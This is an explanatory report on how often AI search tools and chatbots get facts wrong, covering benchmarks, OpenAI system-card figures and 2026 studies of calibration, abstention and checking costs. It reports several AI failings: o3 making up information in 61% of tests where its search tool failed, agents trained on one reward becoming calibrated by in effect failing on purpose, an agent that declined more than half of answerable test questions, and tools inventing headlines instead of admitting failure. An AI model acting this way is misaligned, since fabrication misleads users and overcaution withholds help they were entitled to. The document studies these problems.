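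The filter raises the human score, because OpenAI had already dropped every question on which the first two people disagreed. The third person was also paid and used to this kind of work. A member of the public with a search engine would probably score lower, but OpenAI did not test that.

The same check also found faults in SimpleQA. About half of the 5.6% of answers that didn't match came from mistakes by the third person or the grader. The rest came from the questions, some of which were ambiguous or had different answers on different websites. OpenAI concluded that about 3% of the set was faulty. A perfect solver could lose up to three points this way, more than half of o3's 4.6%. In 2025 Google DeepMind published SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned set of 1,000 questions, because the original had incorrect reference answers, lopsided topics and near-duplicate questions.

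### Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are the generated summaries that Google places above its ordinary search results. Oumi, an AI company, tested them for the *New York Times* by running 4,326 searches with the SimpleQA questions. Between two rounds of testing, accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%.

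Multiplying the two figures gives the share of all answers that were both correct and fully backed:

first round: 0.85 × (1 − 0.37) = 54%

second round: 0.91 × (1 − 0.56) = 40%

So the summaries became more accurate, but users who followed the links to check a summary were less likely to be able to confirm it. This affects only the few people who open the links.

Both changes would make sense if the newer system relied more on what its model had learned in training. It would answer correctly more often, but then attach whichever pages the search returned. SimpleQA has been public since 2024, so its answers may also have entered the training data. The test can't confirm this explanation, and the links may fall short for a more harmless reason. A summary usually adds details to the fact that the user asked for, and the links don't fully support the summary if even one detail is missing from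 them.

Google disputed the test, and the 9% failure rate may not apply to Google searches in general. SimpleQA focuses on obscure facts and favours questions that older OpenAI models got wrong. People mostly search for other things, and the test doesn't show whether AI Overviews do better or worse on those. The faulty questions could also account for up to three of the nine percentage points, but they are unlikely to explain the changes between rounds, since the same faults were present both times.

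Nobody measured how accurately people would have answered using the ordinary results further down the same page, the most important comparison for this product. The nearest substitute is the 94.4% from OpenAI's check. By that standard, AI Overviews have improved from nine points below a careful human searcher to about three points below.

SimpleQA's questions must have answers that don't change, so it also leaves out one of the main reasons to search. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, addressed this in 2026 with a benchmark for answers that change from day to day. If a political party's leader resigned yesterday, an agent that relies on last week's profile to say who leads the party gives an answer that is grounded but wrong. The reference answer also needs a date, so evaluators who test the agent in May and people in June need two answer keys.

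### Finding the source of a quotation

Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism found a much higher error rate in March 2025, when they tested eight AI search tools. They copied an excerpt from each of 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked every tool to identify the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and Grok 3 had the highest, at 94%. ChatGPT answered 134 of its 200 queries incorrectly, expressed doubt in only 15 responses and never declined to answer.

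The researchers used only excerpts that brought up the original article in the first three results when pasted into Google. This implies a human baseline. A person who ran the same searches would have seen the right page every time, and could have failed only by picking the wrong result or miscopying a detail. No people took the test, but a person would presumably have scored close to 100%.

This is the largest human advantage in the tests so far, and the selection rule guarantees most of it. LiveBrowseComp used the opposite rule, excluding questions that a simple search would answer, and people solved 31%. Neither figure measures how often ordinary search answers an ordinary question.

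The task also favors traditional search engines. A long run of exact words matches one page and almost nothing else, but an AI tool often rewrites a request into a shorter query and loses the match. Some publishers had blocked AI companies but not Google from reading their sites, so a person using Google could reach pages that an AI tool could not. Even so, a tool that finds nothing should report that instead of inventing a headline. Companies have since replaced the models behind all eight tools, so the 60% figure from early 2025 is a poor guide to current products.

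### Errors in real conversations

People ask chatbots for explanations and advice as well as names and dates. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI tried to measure errors in this broader use. It took prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and had its models respond with browsing on. A grading model, which could also search the web, then picked out the factual claims in each response and looked for major and minor errors. This produced two rates:

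| | Claims with any error | Responses with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |

The names gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main refer to the slower reasoning model and the faster one that answered most questions.

The first column gives the share of claims that are wrong, and the second gives the share of responses that contain a major error. If every response contained ten claims, each with an independent 4.5% chance of being wrong, 37% of responses would contain at least one error. Only 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's responses contained a major error, so most of its errors were probably minor or concentrated in a few responses. The second column is closer to what a user experiences. A model can lower its claim error rate by padding a response with easy, true statements, but the padding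 doesn't remove a major error from the response.

OpenAI used people in this test only to check the grader. They judged the claims the grader had extracted, and their judgments matched the grader's on 75% of them. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did, which OpenAI took as a reason to trust the grader. That may be right, but OpenAI's staff decided who was correct in each dispute, and OpenAI does not explain in the card how they chose the claims.

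Disagreement on 25% of claims is large compared with an error rate of 4.5%. If the grader wrongly flags 2% of true claims and misses no errors, the actual rates would be about 2.6% for gpt-5-thinking and 10.9% for o3, a reduction of 77% instead of the 65% that OpenAI reported. If the grader flags no true claims but misses half of the errors, the actual rates would be double the reported ones and the reduction would still be 65%. Under either assumption, gpt-5-thinking has a much lower error rate than o3, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the rates.

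OpenAI did not ask people to answer the same prompts. For a fair human baseline, people would need to write full replies to real users with access to a search engine, and the same grader would have to mark those replies without knowing who wrote them. People might do worse on this test than the SimpleQA figure suggests, because a reply with many claims gives them more chances to make a mistake.

#### Lower rates on biographies and general topics

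The same models did much better on two public tests of long answers, LongFact and FActScore. In LongFact, models write detailed answers about either particular things, such as people or places, or broad concepts. In FActScore, they write biographies of notable people. With browsing on, about 1% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were wrong, compared with about 5% of o3's. The rate for gpt-5-thinking is less than a quarter of its rate on ChatGPT conversations.

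Differences between the prompts probably explain much of the gap. A notable person has an encyclopedia entry, and a biography contains many claims, such as nationality and occupation, that are hard to get wrong once the model has found the entry. A ChatGPT user may ask about a local regulation, a faulty appliance or a recent price change, where there is less evidence and pages contradict one another.

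OpenAI also marked the public tests differently. First, o3 listed the claims relevant to the prompt. Another copy of o3 then took these in batches of ten, searched the web and marked each one true, false or unsure. OpenAI does not explain how it counted the "unsure" claims. If it counted only the false ones as errors, claims that o3 could not verify did not raise the error rate, and invented details are often the hardest to verify. In this test o3 also marked its own answers, so it may have missed errors that it tends to classify as true.

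#### When the search tool fails

All of these rates apply only when the search tool works. OpenAI also tested its models with tools deliberately disabled or returning error codes, a situation in which earlier models had sometimes made up the missing information. In these tests, o3 gave deceptive responses 61% of the time, compared with 11% for gpt-5-thinking, which OpenAI had trained to admit when it could not complete a task. People browsing for themselves know when a page hasn't loaded, but a chatbot's user often can't see that a search failed and may not be able to tell whether an answer came from memory or from the web.

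### How the measurements changed in 2026

OpenAI's later figures aren't directly comparable with those it first reported for GPT-5. The discrepancy first appeared with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. According to the news site Aigazine, OpenAI's card for that model gave rates of 0.8% for wrong claims and 5.8% for responses with a major error, compared with 1.1% and 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking. Four months earlier, OpenAI had reported 4.5% and 4.8% for gpt-5-thinking.

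If both sets of figures are right, GPT-5 Thinking's claim-level error rate fell by three quarters while its response-level error rate rose by half. A model update is unlikely to have caused both changes. They could have come from a change in the prompts, in how finely the grader split responses into claims, or in which errors it treated as major. Comparing the newer 0.8% with the original 4.5% therefore doesn't show that errors fell by 80%. Within the newer set, GPT-5.2 Thinking made 27% fewer wrong claims than GPT-5 Thinking. GPT-5.1 Thinking, which came between them, did worse than both, with error rates of 1.5% for claims and 8.8% for responses.

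By mid-2026 OpenAI had replaced typical conversations with difficult ones:

| Model and date of card | Conversations tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Representative of ChatGPT use | gpt-5-thinking: 65% fewer wrong claims than o3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Flagged by users for factual errors | Slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 version | Fact-heavy, user-flagged and high-stakes | About 60% fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant |
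| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Flagged by users for factual errors | Substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test on conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error. OpenAI measured whether the new model, Sol, made any error in its response and whether it repeated the reported one. Sol repeated reported errors significantly less often than GPT-5.5, but its overall error rate was only slightly lower. It seems to have made new errors in place of many of the old ones.

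The August supplement, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), added two more groups of prompts, one representing conversations that depend heavily on facts and the other made up of difficult medical, legal and financial questions. Luna, the smaller model in the family, cut errors by over 60% on the medical, legal and financial questions and by about 30% on the other two groups. OpenAI warns that none of these rates show how often ChatGPT errs in everyday use. Its description mentions web access for the grader but not for the models under test, so the rates may not describe a product with live search.

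OpenAI has a sensible reason for using difficult prompts. When a model rarely errs on ordinary prompts, a test needs a great many responses to detect an improvement. But difficult prompts leave readers without the error rate on ordinary ones, which is the one figure they could apply to their own use.

#### The effect of testing on old failures

Testing on conversations that users have flagged also puts the older model at a disadvantage. Two models might each get 5% of all questions wrong, with errors that are independent of each other. If evaluators test both on the questions the older model got wrong, the older model fails all of them and the newer one fails about 5%. The newer model then appears to make 95% fewer errors, although the two are equally reliable.

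The real effect is smaller, because models don't repeat every mistake and the flagged conversations came from several earlier models. In its September card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI acknowledges the same problem in a different test. Its older models did badly at resisting manipulative prompts, which it says was expected because the prompts had been designed to defeat them. OpenAI does not make that point about hallucinations.

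The August results suggest that the bias was modest in that comparison. Sol and Luna improved about as much on the fact-heavy prompts as on the flagged ones. If testing on old failures had greatly exaggerated the gains, they should have improved clearly more on the flagged prompts.

Users can only flag errors they notice, so the test also leaves out plausible errors that nobody caught, which are the ones most likely to do harm. Comparing models cannot correct for this omission.

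Before releasing Sol, OpenAI estimated how the model would behave in ordinary use by having it rewrite the final response in past ChatGPT conversations and labelling the results automatically. From this it forecast, for example, that about 8.6 in every 100,000 responses would break its harassment policy. It used the same method to look for fabricated facts and described the overall rate as very low, but warned that its judge was less precise for this category. The result comes from a study of misaligned behaviour, so it probably leaves out honest mistakes. Extending the method to all factual errors would be harder because the judge would have to look up each claim, whereas it can recognize forbidden content by reading the response.

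#### Reductions without a starting point

Many of the 2026 results are percentages of an unstated figure. Claimer's *Public evidence library*, which collects companies' statements about AI, records OpenAI's report that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts. Luna then cut errors on high-stakes prompts by a further 60% or more. If the prompts and the measure stayed the same, the two steps multiply:

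(1 − 0.525) × (1 − 0.60) = 0.19

Luna would then make about a fifth as many errors as GPT-5.3 Instant. But that could mean an error rate of 10% instead of 50%, or 1% instead of 5%. A patient would have good reason to check every answer at a 10% error rate, but might reasonably check less often at 1%.

OpenAI twice changed the hallucination rates in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found from archived copies that the post first gave Astra's rate as 4.2% on September 3, 2026. About three hours later the figure was 2%, and by the next evening it was 4.2% again. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. Astra's rate was therefore 66% lower than Sol's at first, then 79% lower, then 66% lower again.

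OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version, the surrounding software and the run, and that the changes were corrections. A variation of a few points is about as large as the 4.2% rate itself. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, pointed out that the system card gives barely any detail about the test and omits even the number of items. The margin of error around 4.2% would be 2.8 points either way with 200 items and about 0.6 points with 5,000.

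The launch figures, like OpenAI's BrowseComp scores, are the best results across effort settings. But OpenAI ran the safety evaluations for its August update to GPT-5.6 at the lowest reasoning settings, because most people use those.

According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company tests false statements about the world separately from "input hallucinations", which concern the material given to the model. The model did better than any earlier Claude on nearly every measure of honesty. Those results can't be ranked against OpenAI's because the two companies use different prompts and definitions.

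#### An update that made more errors

Updates can increase errors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the card for two models that came to ChatGPT on October 7, kept the test on user-flagged conversations. Three weeks later, OpenAI replaced that version of Luna with one that gives shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version had a higher rate of factual errors on all six of OpenAI's measures. OpenAI showed the rates only in a chart. People who use ChatGPT on the free and cheapest plans or without logging in get Luna, while subscribers to the more expensive plans normally get a different model.

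The increase is more notable because the answers got shorter. On OpenAI's set of health questions, the average response shrank by 12%, from 3,361 to 2,970 characters. A shorter response usually contains fewer claims, so the share of responses with an error should fall if each claim is as reliable as before. The six measures may be a claim error rate and a response error rate for each of the three groups of prompts from August. If so, the share of responses with an error rose despite the shorter text. The new version still made fewer errors than the GPT-5.6 Luna that free users had in August.

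## Search agents that are allowed to decline

In several experiments, agents were less likely to say "I don't know" after a search that turned up no clear answer, and ordinary training for search made the problem worse. Researchers have tried to correct this by changing what the training rewards, and by using the agent's stated confidence to decide whether it should answer, search again or stop.

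### Why searching raises confidence

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured how confident a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, was in its wrong answers. The model answered factual questions from memory, then with a search tool, and then with the search tool after reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many questions and the behaviour that earns the most reward is strengthened. The researchers repeated the three steps on mathematics problems, with a tool that runs Python code instead of search. They averaged confidence only over questions the model got wrong all three ways, so each row compares the same questions.

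| Average confidence in wrong answers | No tool | With tool | With tool, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search: Natural Questions | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| Search: HotpotQA | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| Code: AIME 2024 | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| Code: AIME 2025 | 97% | 90% | 88% |
| Code: MATH-500 | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. Faulty code often produces an error message, but a search engine nearly always returns pages that share words with the query, whether or not they answer it. In one example, the model was asked when Bombay became Mumbai, with 1995 as the reference answer. From memory, it answered May 1996 with 80% confidence. Its search then returned one passage that gave the date as November 1995 and another that gave it as March 1996. Despite the conflict, the model chose March 1996 and raised its confidence to 95%, or 100% after training.

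The search questions were about facts and the code questions were about mathematics, which may explain part of the contrast between the tools. The model was still at least 87% confident in its wrong answers when it used code. Search raised the confidence of a much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, in its wrong answers by less than two points on either set of questions, so most of its overconfidence was there before the search.

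The trained agent's confidence was also about the same with a good search engine as with a poor one. On SimpleQA Verified, its calibration error was 61% when it searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and 21% when it used a commercial web search service. The error fell because accuracy rose from 35% to 76%. If the agent was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 96% with Wikipedia and 97% with the commercial service.

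To correct this, Xuan and colleagues trained agents with a reward that depends on the stated confidence *q*, on a scale from 0 to 1:

correct answer: 1 + 0.5 × (1 − (1 − q)²)

wrong answer: −0.5 × q²

If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the agent states confidence *q*, the expected reward is highest where p(1 − q) = (1 − p)q, which means q = p. The agent therefore does best by stating its true chance of being right. A correct answer always receives at least 1, and a wrong one never receives more than 0. An earlier reward lacked this gap and gave zero for any answer stated with zero confidence, whether right or wrong. Agents trained on it became well calibrated partly by, in effect, failing on purpose, and their accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 43% to 22%.

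With the new reward, the 3B agent's calibration error fell from 53% to 30% on Natural Questions and from 61% to 19% on SimpleQA Verified, and its accuracy rose by about two points on each. *DualStake* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same reward to a 7B model and averaged the results over eight sets of questions. Calibration error fell from 52% to 30%, but accuracy also fell, from 37.0% to 33.5%. The paper was comparing the reward with its own competing method, which reached a calibration error of 18% and an accuracy of 37.5%. It also found that an agent was better calibrated when asked for its confidence after the last search than after writing the answer.

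As *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out, a forecaster who always states the average success rate is perfectly calibrated but gives no hint of which answers to trust. Xuan and colleagues got a similar result when they tested their 7B agent on BrowseComp. Training cut its calibration error from 83% to 9% as the agent learned that it was usually wrong, but it barely improved at telling which answers were wrong. The chance that a correct answer carried higher confidence than a wrong one rose only from 70% to 71%.

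### Questions with no answer

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on about 1,200 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions are about the future (who won the 2030 football World Cup), some rest on a false assumption (how many eggs tigers lay), and some leave out essential information (the capital of Georgia, which could be the country or the US state). A model could respond correctly to these by declining, pointing out the problem or asking what the user meant.

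Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the share of correct responses on the unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. The paper's figures for these changes, a 24.0% gain and a 12.8% loss, are relative. Most of the drop on unanswerable questions came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight fell only slightly, from 52.7% to 50.2%.

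When the researchers raised o4-mini's search limit from zero to 19, its accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving at a limit of about seven. Its handling of unanswerable questions kept getting worse, and the cost kept rising.

Models have trouble recognizing unanswerable questions partly because web pages seldom mention that something is unknown. Only 13% to 22% of the documents that models retrieved for these questions indicated that the question had no answer. Models responded correctly at least 89% of the time when all the relevant evidence indicated this, but at most 20% of the time when all of it seemed to support an answer. However, the questions that bring up such warnings may simply be more obviously flawed. When Xie and colleagues added synthetic warnings to the document collection, correct responses rose by less than four points, perhaps because the search tool ranked the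 added documents too low.

Changing the instructions worked better. Telling six of the models that they could decline raised the share of unanswerable questions they handled correctly from 50.2% to 60.2%, and lowered accuracy on answerable ones by only 1.5 points. Adding examples raised that share to 63.4%, so the models still mishandled more than a third.

### How ordinary training discourages declining

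Most search agents train only on answerable questions, with a reward that, like plain accuracy scoring, favours guessing. *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) measured the effect of this training by hiding every passage that stated the answer from the agent's search tool. Before training, a 7B model that was allowed to abstain did so on 47% of these questions. Within 100 training steps, the rate fell to between 3% and 14% across three runs.

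The untrained model was also poor at judging when to decline. Every model that Yang and colleagues tested declined only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was available. Training therefore removed many unnecessary refusals along with the useful ones. It may also teach agents to stop searching too soon. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a finding from another benchmark, SeekBench, that search agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs.

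### Rewarding an agent for declining

*To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tried several ways of teaching a 7B model that searches Wikipedia to decline to answer. The model was tested on three sets of questions that take several steps to answer. In the table, "fine-tuning" means further training on examples from a larger model. The last column is an average over the three sets, so it can differ slightly from what the other columns imply.

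| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Correct among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, no refusal examples | 53.0% | 47.0% | 0% | 53.0% |
| Fine-tuning, 20% refusal examples | 51.2% | 35.7% | 13.1% | 59.5% |
| Reinforcement learning from scratch, no unanswerable questions | 47.2% | 52.3% | 0.5% | 47.4% |
| Reinforcement learning from scratch, 30% unanswerable questions | 30.5% | 17.3% | 52.2% | 58.8% |
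| Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning, 30% unanswerable questions | 55.7% | 42.5% | 1.8% | 56.7% |
| New method, after fine-tuning | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |

Refusal examples helped, but gave the researchers little control. Raising their share from 20% to 30% lowered the refusal rate, to 10.7%.

Reinforcement learning from scratch with 30% unanswerable questions made the agent decline far too often. It declined more than half of the test questions and lost over a third of the correct answers it would otherwise have given. Its remaining answers were no more reliable than those of the agent fine-tuned on 20% refusal examples, which answered nearly twice as many questions. The agent probably learned to decline so often because declining earned full reward on 30% of the training questions and required no searching. The same unanswerable questions had almost no effect on a model that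 had already learned to search from examples, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that a model sometimes tries, and that model hardly ever declined by the time reinforcement learning began.

Another simple method is to give a fixed reward for declining. This failed when the agent was trained from scratch. With a reward of just 0.05, it declined 99.9% of the questions, although declining should be worthwhile only when the chance of being right is below 5%. A proof by Yang and colleagues may explain the collapse. The usual training method compares several attempts at the same question, and divides each attempt's distance from the group's average reward by the spread of rewards in the group. If no attempt is right, both the distance and the spread are proportional to the reward for declining, so the size of that reward cancels out. In a group of 16 with one refusal and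 15 wrong answers, the refusal gets a boost of √15, or about 3.9, whether the reward for declining is 0.05 or 0.9. Yang and colleagues prove this for a penalty on wrong answers, but the algebra is the same.

The new method sets a different reward for each question. The researchers first run an ordinary agent on every training question to estimate its chance of success, *p*, which they treat as at least 5%. A correct answer then earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and declining earns

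1 − p^γ

where γ, the "courage factor", lies between 0 and 1. A lower value makes declining pay less. With γ = 0.2, declining a question that the agent solves 10% of the time earns 0.37, while answering it earns 0.10 on average. For a question that it solves 60% of the time, declining earns 0.10 and answering earns 0.60. The two are equal at a success rate of about 25%, compared with 50% when γ = 1. During training, the software also lowers the reward if the agent declines more often than these estimates imply, and raises it if the agent declines less often.

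Training with γ = 0.2 (last row of the table) gave the best overall result by the researchers' own measure. Compared with the same training without a reward for declining, wrong answers fell from 43.6% to 27.9% of all questions and correct ones from 55.2% to 52.9%, or about seven errors avoided for each correct answer lost.

These results come from one small model searching an encyclopedia and may not hold elsewhere. When Yang and colleagues tested the released agent, it never declined, even when the evidence had been deleted. They allowed it four searches of three passages each, whereas Zhang and colleagues had allowed 20 rounds with five passages per search. The set-up may explain some of the difference, but an agent that declines reliably should still do so when the search settings change.

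### Answer, search again or stop

An agent that doubts its answer can also keep searching. The ordinary wording of its answers is a poor guide to when it should, since 75% of models' wrong answers in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) carried no hedge. A numerical confidence rating is more informative. In *BrowseConf*, Ou, Li and colleagues (2026) had two open models rate their confidence from 0 to 100 on BrowseComp questions. Both were badly overconfident, and even the better one got only 53% right when it stated 90% to 94%. But accuracy was close to zero when confidence was below 70%, and more than double the overall average when it was above 95%. These ratings can rank answers even though they cannot be read as probabilities, a distinction that *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also draws.

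Ou and colleagues used the ranking to decide when the agent should try again. If the confidence in an answer reaches a threshold, the software returns that answer. Otherwise, the agent starts again, up to ten times. If no answer reaches the threshold, the software returns the one with the highest confidence. The researchers set the threshold using 500 separate questions.

| gpt-oss-120b on BrowseComp | Accuracy | Average attempts |
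|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 33.8% | 1 |
| Majority vote | 47.5% | 10 |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 52.2% | 10 |
| Retry when confidence is low | 52.1% | 3.76 |
| Retry, ruling out earlier answers | 54.5% | 3.87 |

Retrying matched the weighted vote with fewer than half as many attempts. The other model, DeepSeek-V3.1, improved from 29.5% to 41.8%, with an average of 5.72 attempts. A third version gave the agent a summary of its previous attempt. The researchers warn that this summary can make the agent overconfident in a wrong answer.

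The agent in these tests could not decline, because it was instructed to assume that every question had an answer and never to report that it couldn't find one. A product could replace the final step with "I don't know", but many errors would remain. The agent averaged 3.87 attempts per question, so at most 32% of the questions used all ten, and at least 68% ended with an answer above the threshold. Of all answers, 54.5% were right. Even if every correct answer was above the threshold, at least a fifth of the answers that passed it were wrong.

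*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) proposes that declining could also be the signal to search again, in a system where one model searches and another answers. When the researchers forced the answering model to respond where it had declined, its accuracy dropped substantially, so its refusals carried information.

### How much declining is too much

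The main objection is that an agent that declines is useless on the hard questions, where people most need help. In the Korean test, people left 73% of the questions blank, and few customers would pay for an agent that did the same. Unlike a refusal, a wrong candidate can still give the user a useful lead when it is easy to check. Zhang and colleagues raise a separate concern that their reward could teach agents to decline more often on minority cultures and less widely used languages, because models tend to know less about them.

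How often a search agent should decline depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. A wrong guess in a pub quiz is harmless. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an injured person who asks how long they have to file a legal complaint. A wrong answer could lose that person the case, while "I don't know" would send them to someone who does.

Zhang and colleagues' results show how the balance shifts. The scores below are points per 100 questions, with a penalty of *k* for each wrong answer.

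| | Answered | Correct | Wrong | k = 1/3 | k = 1 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for declining | 98.8 | 55.2 | 43.6 | 40.7 | 11.6 | −75.6 |
| New method, γ = 0.2 | 80.8 | 52.9 | 27.9 | 43.6 | 25.0 | −30.8 |
| New method, γ = 1 | 61.7 | 45.8 | 15.9 | 40.5 | 29.9 | −1.9 |
| Fixed reward of 0.8 | 55.9 | 42.6 | 13.3 | 38.2 | 29.3 | 2.7 |

The agent's first refusals mostly replace wrong answers. Going from the first row to the second removes 15.7 errors and 2.3 correct answers. Going from the second to the third removes another 12.0 errors, but also 7.1 correct answers. The researchers' preferred setting is therefore best only when the penalty for errors is small. At k = 1, the more cautious version of their method scores about the same as the fixed reward. At k = 3, the fixed reward scores slightly higher, and it is the only one of the four that beats an agent that never answers.

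Telling a model to decline when uncertain can also suppress correct answers. Zong and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini without search on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure facts, and asked for a best guess whenever it declined. With no special instruction, it answered 97% of the questions and got 53% of those wrong. When told to say "I don't know" if uncertain, it answered only 29%, with 22% wrong, and withheld more than half of the correct answers it could have given. Using the model's stated confidence to select 56% of the questions kept 82% of the correct answers, and 32% of the selected answers were wrong.

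Whether the first result counts as over-declining also depends on *k*. Per 100 questions, the instruction produced about 23 correct answers and 6 wrong ones, while selection by confidence produced 38 and 18, so the instruction scores higher once *k* passes about 1.3. A user who has to act on an answer without checking it might well prefer the model that declined 71% of the time.

An agent can't set the right refusal rate unless someone tells it how much harm a wrong answer would do. Without that guidance, a model still applies its own threshold. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B tended to answer unless its confidence was below about 39%. That threshold would suit a user for whom a wrong answer does about 0.6 times as much harm as a correct answer does good, which is far too lenient for legal deadlines. The objection is strongest against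 a single refusal rate for everyone. Products could let users choose how cautious the agent should be, or offer its best guess separately with a clear warning.

### Agents that are too cautious

There is much less evidence of underconfidence than of overconfidence. Schwarz (2026), in *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident*, describes cases from FutureSearch, a company that tests forecasting agents. Expert forecasters reviewed 130 of the worst forecasts by an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6. One question, asked in October 2025, was whether New York's mayoral election would draw more than 1.3 million ballots. The agent found that 1.1 million people had voted in the primary and multiplied that by the historical ratio of 1.22 to get 1.34 million, but it called the ratio unstable and put the chance at 25%. More than two million people voted. In another case, the UN Security Council adopted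 a ceasefire resolution without an American veto in just the way the agent had described, but the agent had given this an 8% chance.

Because the reviewers looked only at the worst forecasts, these cases don't show how often the agent was too cautious. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 8% happen 8% of the time, and the forecaster's notes may well mention how they could happen. The election estimate was also only 3% above the threshold, so some doubt was reasonable, though 25% was low. Forecasting also differs from browsing because no page has the answer yet.

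A model's caution can be better justified on one set of factual questions than on another. When Kalai and colleagues pushed GPT-5 mini to guess on SimpleQA, only about one in ten of its extra answers was right. On PopQA, about 36% of its guesses on the questions it had declined were right. Declining those questions was a mistake only for users who consider a wrong answer less than about 0.6 times as bad as a correct answer is good.

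Unnecessary refusals are harder to identify in search agents. Yang and colleagues trained a 7B agent to abstain. It declined to answer 38% of questions when they had deleted the evidence and 28% when the evidence was still there. Some of that 28% may be excessive caution, but an agent is also right to decline if its search missed the relevant passage.

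## What an error rate costs once answers are checked

Penalty scoring deducts the same number of points for every wrong answer, but an error that goes unnoticed can do far more harm than one the user catches, which loses only the time taken to check and replace the answer. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, combines these losses to calculate how much checking a given error rate requires.

### How long an answer is worth checking

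Lijo, an independent researcher, treats checking as a search for an error that may or may not be there. If the answer is wrong, the checker needs k₀ minutes on average to find that out (k₀ has nothing to do with the penalty *k*). Repairing the answer then takes R minutes. An error that escapes costs c minutes of somebody's time later on. The checker has no idea where the error is, so every minute of looking has the same chance of turning it up, and the chance of having found it after *t* minutes is

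1 − e^(−t/k₀)

With k₀ = 5, a five-minute check finds 63% of errors and a ten-minute check finds 86%.

One more minute of checking costs one minute. It brings a benefit only if the answer is wrong, the checker has not yet noticed, and the error turns up in that minute. The benefit is then c − R, because the user pays for a repair instead of an escaped error. If a fraction *w* of answers are wrong, the expected saving from the next minute is

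w × e^(−t/k₀) × (c − R) / k₀

This is largest at the start, when t = 0. Checking is therefore worth starting only if

w > k₀ / (c − R)

Call this threshold w₀. Above it, the checker should carry on until the expected saving has dropped to one minute, which happens at

t = k₀ × ln(w / w₀)

Lijo's example uses k₀ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, so an escaped error takes ten hours to undo. The threshold is 5/590, or 0.85%. GPT-5.5 got 48% of its answers wrong in the Korean test, and at that rate it is worth spending about 20 minutes checking each answer. If an escaped error takes only 20 minutes to undo, the threshold rises to 50% and the same answers are not worth checking.

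The table holds k₀ and R fixed and varies the cost of an escaped error. The last column uses 4.6%, o3's error rate on SimpleQA with browsing.

| Cost of an escaped error | Threshold | Best checking time, 48% wrong | Best checking time, 4.6% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 50% | none | none |
| 1 hour | 10% | 8 minutes | none |
| 10 hours | 0.85% | 20 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 100 hours | 0.08% | 32 minutes | 20 minutes |

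Checking time grows only with the logarithm of the error rate. When errors have serious consequences, cutting an agent's error rate to a tenth saves the checker about 12 minutes per answer, whether the rate falls from 50% to 5% or from 10% to 1%.

A better agent saves the user time but doesn't reduce the number of errors that get past checking. A checker who follows the formula stops when the chance of a remaining error has fallen to w₀, so in the ten-hour example 0.85% of answers are still wrong after checking, whether the agent's error rate started at 48% or 4.6%. That share falls only when the agent's own error rate drops below w₀ or checking becomes faster. If links to the exact passage cut k₀ from five minutes to one, the share would fall to 0.17%.

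Lijo assumes that an answer contains at most one error, that checkers never reject a correct answer, that repairs always work, and that the checker uses the full time even after finding the error. The last assumption fits an answer that is a long report better than one that is a single name. If checkers stop as soon as they find the error, the time limit at a 48% error rate rises to 23 minutes, but the average time spent falls to about 15 minutes.

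The user also has to know the error rate on their own tasks, and a benchmark of unusually hard questions is a poor guide to that. To be 95% confident that an agent's error rate is below 0.85%, a user would have to check 352 of its answers on those tasks and find every one correct.

### Minutes per correct answer

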